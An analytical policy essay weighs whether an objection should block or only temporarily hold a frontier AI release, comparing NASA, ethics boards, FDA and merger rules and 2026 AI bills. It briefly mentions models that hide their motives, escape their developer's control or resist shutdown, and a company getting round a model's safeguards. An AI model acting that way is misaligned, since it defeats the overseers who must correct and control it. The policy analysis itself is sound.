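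In July 1985, after an earlier flight damaged a seal, NASA had also imposed a formal launch constraint on all later flights. Mulloy, whose own project the constraint would have delayed, waived it six times in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk.

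The Challenger disaster shows how a sound objection can fail to reach the people who need to hear it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about Thiokol's concern. But Challenger is a single case, and people study it because the objection proved correct. Judging a blocking default also requires knowing how many launches NASA delayed over groundless worries and how many flights landed safely after someone had objected.

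A separate warning that morning shows how hard such counting would be. Rockwell, which was responsible for the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The commission found this warning ambiguous and criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. It also determined that the ice had not caused the accident, yet a strict block based on Rockwell's objection might have saved the crew that morning.

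### A supervisor with the power to stop a release

Thiokol's managers depended on NASA for business, and Mulloy could waive a restriction on his own project. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to prevent both problems in AI companies. Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for the outside evaluators it plans to admit, but its plan lacks three features that Rosenbacke and colleagues point to in reply: a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately restrict what the bank does.

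One proposal would place an independent supervisory team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees. The participating laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own critics directly. The team would take a concern to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

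A person who did not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop any action on a short, published list. The suggested actions are starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The laboratory would publish who held each power, who could override it, and which body had to be told about an override. Later rules would also make every override public.

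If each step in the invented example had a three-day limit, the reviewer's objection, made ten days before launch, would reach the board seven days before launch and the independent body four days before. That body would have to decide by the day before launch, without the native speakers' results. It could stop the release until the results arrived, even if the chief executive wanted to keep the original date.

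Rosenbacke and colleagues expect supervisors to resolve most concerns long before they need to stop anything, as bank supervisors do. But they also give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which was too reluctant to use its strongest power on Credit Suisse. It had expressed concerns for years and used many of its other powers, but not that one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

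Proponents of this proposal acknowledge that much of it is untested. For now, they ask laboratories only to publish information about their decisions and who controls them. Stops would come later, first through a contract and eventually through a law. The independent body the proposal calls for doesn't exist, and nobody has settled what evidence would justify a stop or how long one could last. A laboratory facing an expensive stop might leave the contract or move the work to another country. The first company to sign would also slow only itself, so the stops would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed.

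Their paper collects fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons, but calls them "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may have a stake in the idea.

### The veto held by research ethics boards

A strict block already operates in American research on human subjects. Universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, which must approve a study covered by the federal rules before it begins. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112) lets officials of the institution reject a study that the board has approved, but not approve one that it hasn't. A dean who thinks the board is being unreasonable therefore can't waive its decision as Mulloy waived the launch constraint. The Food and Drug Administration has the same rule for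 the research it regulates (eCFR, *Review by institution*).

The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out how these boards work. Each must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may provide information about a study but may not otherwise take part in reviewing it. Approval ordinarily requires a majority of the members present, so a tied vote blocks the study. A board that refuses permission must give written reasons and allow the researcher to respond.

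The ethics boards show that a government can make a strict block part of routine research while giving researchers reasons and a right of reply. The regulations aren't evidence of how often boards stop dangerous studies or delay harmless ones. The boards are also less independent than the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, since only one member has to come from outside the institution.

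An ethics board also has an easier question to answer than a frontier AI reviewer does. It mainly protects the people who take part in a particular study, and under the rules, it should not consider possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A frontier AI reviewer often worries about people who will never use the model, and about what strangers might do with it months after release. Those risks are harder to estimate, so the reviewer is more likely to be wrong.

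### Could one stubborn reviewer stop everything?

If any reviewer can block a release alone, a developer has to satisfy the most cautious person on the panel. An HHS rule prevents this on ethics boards. For certain low-risk studies, one experienced member may approve the research alone, but only a meeting of the board can reject it.

If the five reviewers in the invented example decided by majority vote, the four who didn't object would probably approve the model, and it would launch on schedule with the native-speaker tests unfinished. Majority voting protects the developer from a stubborn reviewer, but it also lets the others outvote a reviewer who has noticed something they missed.

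Who gets to vote also matters. Only Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing vigorously in Thiokol's private discussion, but the commission found that most of the company's engineers shared their doubts. The four managers approved the launch, though a vote among the engineers might well have stopped it.

Another solution is to let one reviewer start a block but require someone else to decide whether it continues. The independent body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues could make that decision. The reviewer could also say at the start what evidence would settle the objection. In the invented example, the reviewer might agree to withdraw it if the safeguards held up against native speakers of six languages. If the reviewer then asked for a seventh language, the developer could ask the independent body to rule that the developer had done enough.

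Reviewers should not each have an indefinite veto with no appeal, because one stubborn reviewer could then block a release forever. Something close to that rule can work for rocket launches because many of the problems that delay them pass quickly. NASA called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Doubts about whether an AI model is hiding its motives are unlikely to be resolved that quickly.

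Two versions of the blocking default are easier to defend. A panel could refuse a release by vote, and the company's leadership could not overrule it. Or a single reviewer could stop a release until an independent body ruled on the objection. The second version would keep the English-only objection in force long enough for the native speakers to finish their work, but it needs a rule for what happens if the independent body doesn't decide in time. If the model stays blocked, a slow or understaffed body could still give a stubborn reviewer an indefinite veto, but if the model is released, the developer can get its way by waiting.

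## The case for a temporary hold that a regulator or court must confirm

A temporary hold gives the reviewer time to find support for an objection, but anyone who wants to keep the model off the market after the hold expires must persuade a regulator or judge.

In the invented example, the native speakers will finish their tests 15 days after the planned release, so a 30-day hold starting on that release date would last long enough to get the results. If the safeguards passed, the reviewer would withdraw the objection and the model would be released at about the same time as under a blocking default. The two rules differ only when a dispute outlasts the hold. A reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding its motives may have no decisive test to offer within 30 days, or even long afterward. A blocking default would keep that model unreleased, while a temporary hold would end unless a regulator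 or court shared the suspicion.

A temporary hold based on a mistaken objection delays deployment by at most a few weeks, so it is easier to let a single reviewer start one than to give that reviewer a veto. But a correct objection may take longer than a few weeks to prove.

American regulators already work to deadlines of this kind for drug trials and mergers. The two systems differ in who has to act once the regulator objects, and most AI proposals from 2026 resemble one or the other.

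### Drug trials and mergers

Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects within that time.

If FDA reviewers find a problem, they normally try to settle it with the company first. If that fails, the agency imposes a clinical hold, by telephone if necessary, and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company sends a complete answer, the FDA is supposed to respond within another 30 days, but the trial stays on hold if the agency is late. Without a hold, a trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond.

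The FDA can put a trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also do so if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess that risk, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. An AI regulator with the same power could hold the model in the invented example solely because the developer had tested it only in English. The developer would then have a strong reason to finish the other tests quickly.

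But a clinical hold is temporary only in that the FDA may lift it. No court has to confirm it, and it has no expiry date. A company can appeal to more senior FDA officials, but if they agree with the reviewers, the hold stays until the company satisfies the FDA or gives up.

Merger law requires the government to act if it wants to extend a waiting period. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. If neither agency objects, they may merge. An agency that wants a closer look must send a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days run out, which usually happens in only 2 or 3 percent of deals. The companies then can't complete the merger until 30 days after they have substantially complied with the request.

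When that second period ends, the agency must either let the merger go ahead or ask a federal judge to block it. Even after the agency sues, the companies can merge unless the judge orders them not to, but they usually agree to wait for the ruling.

If merger law applied to the invented example, the regulator could demand the native-speaker tests, and the developer couldn't launch until 30 days after supplying the results. If the regulator was still worried, it would then have to convince a judge to block the launch. The developer would gain nothing by answering slowly, because that would delay its own launch, whereas OpenAI's blueprint has no such protection against stalling.

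### Anthropic's June framework

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an approach closer to merger law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative about how to do this. It lists remedies and safeguards for lawmakers to combine as they see fit, and suggests that they could begin with a lighter version.

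Under the main option, a government agency would read the reports that developers and their independent evaluators publish, and look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards working.

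The last violation covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists studied the English-only tests and concluded that the model was dangerous, the agency could not act unless the developer or the evaluator had reached the same conclusion, or one of the procedural violations had occurred.

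The reviewer's objection in the invented example might not be enough either. The reviewer said that a number in the safety case lacked support, not that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If the reviewer had asked for time to run the tests with native speakers and the developer had refused, the agency could perhaps treat the refusal as a failure to provide enough time or access. The objection's legal force would depend a good deal on how the reviewer had framed it.

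This restriction would protect developers from officials who dislike them, but it would also make the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations. If that agency also enforced the rules, it could write the finding it needed and the restriction would offer little protection, so lawmakers would have to keep evaluation and enforcement separate.

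A further safeguard would require the agency to file a lawsuit instead of imposing remedies itself. Lawmakers could make an exception for imminent catastrophic risks, allowing the agency to impose a provisional remedy immediately. The remedy would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. This exception is the closest part of the framework to a temporary hold. Anthropic doesn't suggest how long the period should be, and offers fast-tracked lawsuits as an alternative to provisional remedies.

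The framework is weakest on timing. Evaluators would review a developer's latest risk report, and developers would have to publish one only every six months. The framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a particular model goes on sale, and the proposed ban applies to "further" models. In the invented example, the agency would probably get involved after the launch, when it could seek a fine, restrict the model or hold up the developer's next one. That might deter a company that expects to release another model within months, but a hold can't keep a dangerous model from the public unless the evaluation comes before the release.

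### The October draft and its critics

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much narrower power to block. To use it, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster above a set size, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

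Independent evaluators would still check the models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then take its evidence to a judge in Washington. Commerce could not pause the model in the meantime. If Commerce took three weeks to prepare a case and the judge took two months to decide it, the public could use the model throughout, unless the judge granted an emergency order.

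Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to win. But in a close case, an instruction that mentions only the harm of blocking could lead the judge to rule for the developer.

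The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also give the Commerce Department no power to write standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

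An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, which is partly true. The framework included enforcement through courts and limits on an agency's discretion, but it also let the agency go to court if an evaluator was unqualified or lacked access. Under the terms Stanciuc and Hashim describe, Commerce would have to prove the danger even if the developer had kept the evidence from the evaluator.

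The two documents also differ in ambition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the June framework, called for powers to block or deter dangerous deployments, and these powers went beyond any proposal then before Congress. By October, a House bill contained stronger blocking powers than Anthropic's draft. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

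Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a hostile government, and the company had a recent reason for it. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently. Officials eventually lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

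The government had in effect imposed a temporary hold with no published standard, deadline or hearing. Sexton wants Congress to replace such improvised decisions with mandatory vetting, and argues that any decision to block or release a model should be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Both approvals and blocks would therefore expire, which makes sense for approvals if people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. But Sexton doesn't say how long either should last, or whether a model could stay on the market if its approval expired before it was reviewed again.

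### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed temporary hold is in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess their safety work continuously. If the evaluator determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, but would not have to.

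The secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days.

Suppose the secretary serves such an order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lapses on 15 April, so the secretary has five days after the decision deadline to replace it with a final order. If the developer asks for the hearing on 1 March, the secretary must decide by 31 March, and the provisional order ends no later than a week after the decision.

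A final order requires a full written finding that the risk is imminent. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts. If a provisional order lapses, the secretary can't issue another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

Although these orders expire, no independent body has to confirm them. The secretary issues the provisional order, conducts the hearing or picks the officer who does, and issues the final order. Courts can't review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The developer can then sue, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A hostile secretary could therefore hold up a model for six weeks before a judge considered whether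 the evidence justified the order.

Developers would still have better protection than Anthropic had in June. The secretary would have to give reasons, say what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export directive issued on other grounds might still be lawful.

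The secretary could limit an order to particular users, uses or channels of access, or to the time when certain safeguards were missing, rather than stop a whole release. In the invented example, the secretary could let the developer launch on schedule in English and block use in other languages until the native speakers had finished.

That would be a sensible response to the objection, but the secretary probably couldn't order it, because an untested language is a reason to look for a danger and doesn't establish that one is present or impending. Sexton complains more broadly that the bill never requires any evaluator or official to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

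### Other proposals in Congress

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The company would have to sue to get its model released, which reverses the roles in Anthropic's October draft. Stan reported in September that the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

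Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would instead guarantee time for inspection. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release and fine those that failed to comply at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine would not apply to a developer that complied and then released a model that worried the NSA. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

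The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, works more like a clinical hold. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as the system resisting a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The incident must have happened outside structured testing, so a reviewer's doubts about an unreleased model would not be enough.

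| Proposal | Who has to act to stop a model | Time limits | If nobody takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency sues, or in an emergency imposes a provisional remedy | A "set period" for provisional remedies | The provisional remedy ends |
| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department petitions a court | Evaluators report within 72 hours | The developer can release the model |
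| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | The order lapses |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government blocks the model | None published | The block would presumably stand |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA receives the model to inspect | 21 days before release | The developer can release the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security issues an order after an incident | The company has 48 hours to seek reconsideration and 60 days to go to court | The order stands |

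None of these proposals has become law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending, with no action since its referral to committee in July. The Senate talks had also stalled by the end of September, and Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

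### Would developers wait out the clock?

People who favour a blocking default worry that a developer could wait for a hold to expire. How well waiting would work depends on what the regulator has to prove. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can extend a hold only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer has much of the relevant evidence. A developer that expected bad results from the native-speaker tests might take seven weeks over them instead of three. The licensed evaluator's right to see the company's records at any time would help, but the evaluator still couldn't get results from tests that nobody had run.

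The drug and merger rules both prevent this. The FDA can keep a trial on hold because information is missing, and in a merger the final 30 days don't begin until the companies have supplied what the agency asked for. Congress could apply either rule to AI. Anthropic's June framework includes a weaker version, under which an evaluator's lack of time or access would itself be a violation.

The regulator may also run out of time. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically. If a hold lapsed because officials were busy, the public would be no safer than if an evaluation deadline had passed under OpenAI's blueprint. But ruling only on objections would take less work than evaluating every model. If reviewers objected to one of six models submitted in a quarter, the regulator would have one dispute to settle. The merger agencies manage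 their workload similarly, by looking closely at only a few deals.

A lapsed hold matters most for open-weight models. If new evidence appears after a hosted model goes on sale, the regulator can impose another hold, but that would come too late for published weights. The FDA's rule that a hold lasts until the regulator lifts it is therefore easier to justify for open-weight releases.

### Can courts confirm a hold?

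Requiring a court's approval is the best protection against a hold that officials impose for political reasons. It also makes the hold depend on how quickly a judge can understand the dispute. Merger cases often take months even though judges have more than a century of antitrust decisions to guide them, and they have almost no comparable decisions for frontier AI.

In the invented example, a judge might have to decide whether one attempt with machine-translated prompts was an adequate substitute for native speakers. Each side would bring experts, and the judge could appoint a neutral one, but that would take time. Judges could decide faster if they deferred to the regulator, as they largely would under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer would then have less protection from a mistaken or biased regulator.

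How quickly a court can rule on a hold depends partly on the legal question it must answer. Under Anthropic's June framework, a judge might have to decide whether an evaluator had enough access, or whether the evaluator's report had found a significant risk. Courts routinely answer questions like these. Under the October draft, the judge would have to predict whether a model was about to contribute to a catastrophe, which is difficult even for specialists. A court could probably confirm or end a hold much sooner under the June version, but it would be relying on the evaluator to have judged the risk correctly.

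An outside reviewer's objection cannot start a hold by itself under the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or either of Anthropic's proposals. An official has to act first. Congress could change this in the FRONTIER Act by making an evaluator's referral stop the release for, say, ten days while the secretary decides whether to issue an order. Congress would also have to let evaluators refer a serious gap in the evidence, not only an imminent catastrophic risk.

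In the invented example, the reviewer objected ten days before the launch. If the referral followed three days later, the automatic hold would end three days after the planned release date. If the secretary found the objection weak, the hold would delay the release by at most three days. If the secretary thought the tests were necessary, a provisional order would leave more than enough time to finish them. An evaluator could still abuse this system by raising a new objection each time a hold expired, so Congress would need to limit repeat holds, as the bill already limits repeat provisional orders by the secretary.

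## Whether a wrongful release costs more than a wrongful delay

In the invented example, a developer that waits for the native speakers' tests loses about two weeks of sales if the safeguards turn out to work. If it launches on schedule and they don't work, a stranger may get help with a biological weapon. Five quantities determine which mistake is worse on average:

- p is the chance that the objection points to a real and harmful flaw.
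- H is the harm the flawed model would do if nobody ever recalled it.
- r is the share of H that a recall after release would still avert.
- d is the cost of one day's delay.
- T is the number of days it takes to resolve the objection.

If the developer waits, it pays d × T whether the reviewer is right or wrong. If it releases the model, there is a chance p that the flaw is real. A recall would then prevent part of the harm and leave (1 − r) × H. Blocking therefore pays when

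p × (1 − r) × H > d × T

Dividing both sides by (1 − r) × H gives the break-even probability, above which waiting has the lower expected loss. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Cost of waiting (d × T) | Harm a recall can't avert ((1 − r) × H) | Blocking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: d = $20 million, T = 18, H = $10 billion, r = 0.5 | $360 million | $5 billion | 7.2% |
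| Published weights: the same, but r = 0 | $360 million | $10 billion | 3.6% |
| Slow dispute, milder harm: d = $20 million, T = 180, H = $1 billion, r = 0.9 | $3.6 billion | $100 million | Never |

In the last case, waiting costs 36 times as much as the harm it could prevent, so blocking would lose money even if the reviewer were definitely right. The 18 days in the other two cases match the length of the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June.

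A default rule has to cover many objections, including ones whose p nobody knows. Suppose reviewers raise 20 objections like the first one, and only one of the 20 is correct. Blocking all 20 releases costs $7.2 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm, so the advisory default does better. If all 20 were open-weight releases, blocking would prevent $10 billion of harm at the same cost. The same reviewer accuracy can therefore justify a blocking default for open weights and an advisory one for hosted models.

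### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that waiting will show whether the objection is correct and that the developer can then fix any flaw cheaply. But tests can miss flaws. If the native speakers would find only 60 percent of real weaknesses, waiting would prevent only 60 percent of the expected harm, and the break-even probability for the hosted model would rise from 7.2 to 12 percent.

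It also treats a block as all or nothing. A developer that launched in English and held back other languages would lose much less than $20 million a day, so a smaller p would justify the restriction. And it leaves out any extra testing developers do because they expect objections to block releases.

H is an average, so it is $10 billion both for a flaw certain to cause $10 billion of fraud and for a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a $10 trillion catastrophe. Many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe, especially if it could kill people on a scale that no one could compensate for. H also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand instead, H falls to $1 billion and the break-even probability for the hosted model rises to 72 percent.

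Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses as if delays and bad releases harmed the same people.

### When waiting is worth something

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the standard example is a decision about whether to build on wilderness. A landowner who waits a year can still build, but can't restore the wilderness if they build first and then learn how much people valued it.

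The same reasoning can justify holding a model that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $3 billion of benefits, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm. Releasing it now is worth $3 billion minus $500 million, or $2.5 billion. But if 18 days of tests would reveal any such flaw and let the developer remove it, and the delay would cost $360 million, waiting is worth $2.64 billion.

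If the developer learns nothing in the 18 days, it faces the same choice afterward and has lost $360 million. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to wait. A hold over the English-only objection gives the developer the native speakers' results, but a 30-day hold over suspected hidden motives would cost $600 million and might produce no new evidence.

Waiting could also help if the developer used the time to make the model safer overall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing into safety research would halve the monthly risk of catastrophe every 2.9 months. At that rate, 18 days would cut the risk by about 13 percent, but no company would stop serving customers to achieve that. Gan also stresses that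 nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A short block is therefore easier to justify if it allows a specific test than if it relies on general progress in safety.

### Learning from the release itself

Developers also learn about a model by releasing it. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that if regulators discover harms mainly through real-world use, they should generally favour faster adoption, and more so if they can reverse adoption.

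Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyze when a regulator should allow an activity in order to learn whether it is harmful. In their basic model, the regulator learns this only after a firm has tried the activity, and can then order the firm to undo it at a cost. The regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it exceeds a threshold.

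Suppose a product is equally likely to bring $10 million a year in benefits or $12 million a year in harm, and the regulator learns which after one year, with five more to go. Allowing the product has an expected loss of $1 million in the first year. There is then an even chance that the product is good and brings another $50 million, which is worth $25 million on average. If it is bad, the regulator pays to undo it. Allowing the product is therefore worth $24 million minus half the cost of undoing it, so the regulator should block it in advance only if undoing it would cost more than $48 million.

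The cost of reversing a release plays much the same role as r. A developer can withdraw a hosted model fairly cheaply but cannot recall published weights at any price. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a firm can deliberately raise the cost of undoing its activity. They suggest that Facebook made a break-up costlier by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. An AI developer could similarly sign up hospitals and government agencies quickly, so that withdrawing the model later would disrupt them.

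The model fits the English-only dispute badly in one respect, because the developer can learn the answer without releasing anything. Learning from users is also a poor way to study this danger, because if a user gets round the filters in another language, the developer may find out only after that person has the instructions. With ordinary errors, such as bad medical billing codes, the developer learns a lot from early use and the errors do little lasting damage.

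Some economists recommend releasing a technology gradually. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that can't be scaled back, where people learn both by waiting and by using it. The regulator knows less than the firm, and the firm cares too little about harm or gains too much from success. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows probably has private reasons for caution, and its caution then helps everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time.

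For a disputed release, this suggests admitting the twenty English-speaking hospitals first and adding more customers as test results arrive. A developer can expand access gradually this way if it hosts the model, but it can't restrict published weights to a fraction of users.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) divides a product's life into a testing phase before release and a learning phase after it. The product is either good or bad for society, and everyone updates the probability that it is good as evidence arrives. An ideal planner would use three cut-offs for this probability. During testing, the planner abandons the product if the probability falls below the lowest cut-off and releases it if the probability rises above the highest. After release, the planner withdraws the product if bad news pushes the probability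 below the middle cut-off.

The firm in Henry and colleagues' model earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip the tests, release immediately and never withdraw. Regulators can make it pay for harm, order it to withdraw a product, or combine that power with advance approval. They conclude that approval plus withdrawal works better than liability when a good product brings large benefits to people who don't pay the firm for them. Liability lowers the firm's expected profit, and a firm that already misses out on much of the product's value may then give up testing too early. When those benefits are small, liability works better because it discourages a firm that would otherwise be too keen to go ahead.

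A regulator that can use liability, approval and withdrawal should drop liability when the outside benefits are large, and set lenient standards for the other two so that firms keep testing. Frontier AI probably has such benefits, for instance when a researcher uses a model to find a treatment. On this analysis, OpenAI's blueprint relies on the wrong tool, because it gives CAISI no power of approval and leaves much of the deterrence to lawsuits. The analysis also counts against a rule that one open objection stops a release, since that is hardly a lenient standard.

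The case for leniency rests on a model in which withdrawal costs nothing and ends the harm. That is roughly true of a hosted AI model that gives bad advice, but false for published weights or for instructions that a user has already copied. The paper doesn't rank approval alone against withdrawal alone. Henry and colleagues come closer to an answer in a 2018 draft, where they call advance regulation the natural instrument when withdrawal is very costly, and give oil drilling in sensitive areas, genetically modified organisms and mergers as examples. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's threshold supports the same conclusion.

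### What a day of delay costs

The $20 million a day in the worked example could be much too high or much too low. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which calculates how long defenders should have a model before the public does, found no public data for estimating the cost of delay, so it tried a range of values. It also warns that a laboratory weighing its own costs may choose a shorter period than is best for society.

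A developer's lost sales are a poor measure of the loss to society. If a customer uses a competitor's model for 16 days, the developer loses the whole sale, but society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. But a hospital may gain far more from a model than it pays, and that gain doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Medicine is the strongest example of a benefit that people can lose by waiting. Drug regulators face a similar choice, since patients can die waiting for a good drug or from taking a bad one. But if scientists can keep using the previous model, an 18-day hold on a new one loses only the extra progress they would have made with it in that time. That loss might be large if the new model is a breakthrough in drug design and close to zero if it is a minor update.

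Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for speed on behalf of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and objects as someone alive today who, at 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. Counting only people alive now doesn't settle whether to move faster, because the same people who could benefit from medicine made possible by superintelligence could also die in the catastrophe.

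Even Bostrom's argument allows for a short hold. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to reach advanced capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is when a release block applies.

In software defence, a delay can hold up defenders longer than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a substitute. A state agency may steal the weights or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of software wait. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, so restriction gives the attackers a head start.

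One remedy is to give selected defenders the model early. Commey calculates the chance that they deploy protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. With the baseline numbers, that chance is about 70 percent for a one-year window and about 11 percent for an 18-day window. A short hold would do little to help defenders unless they could deploy protection much faster than Commey assumes.

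But opportunistic attackers, like the novice in the invented example, usually have few substitutes for the model, so a release gives them nearly its full benefit. Commey's argument is therefore much weaker against a hold over biological misuse than against a hold over hacking tools that foreign intelligence services already have.

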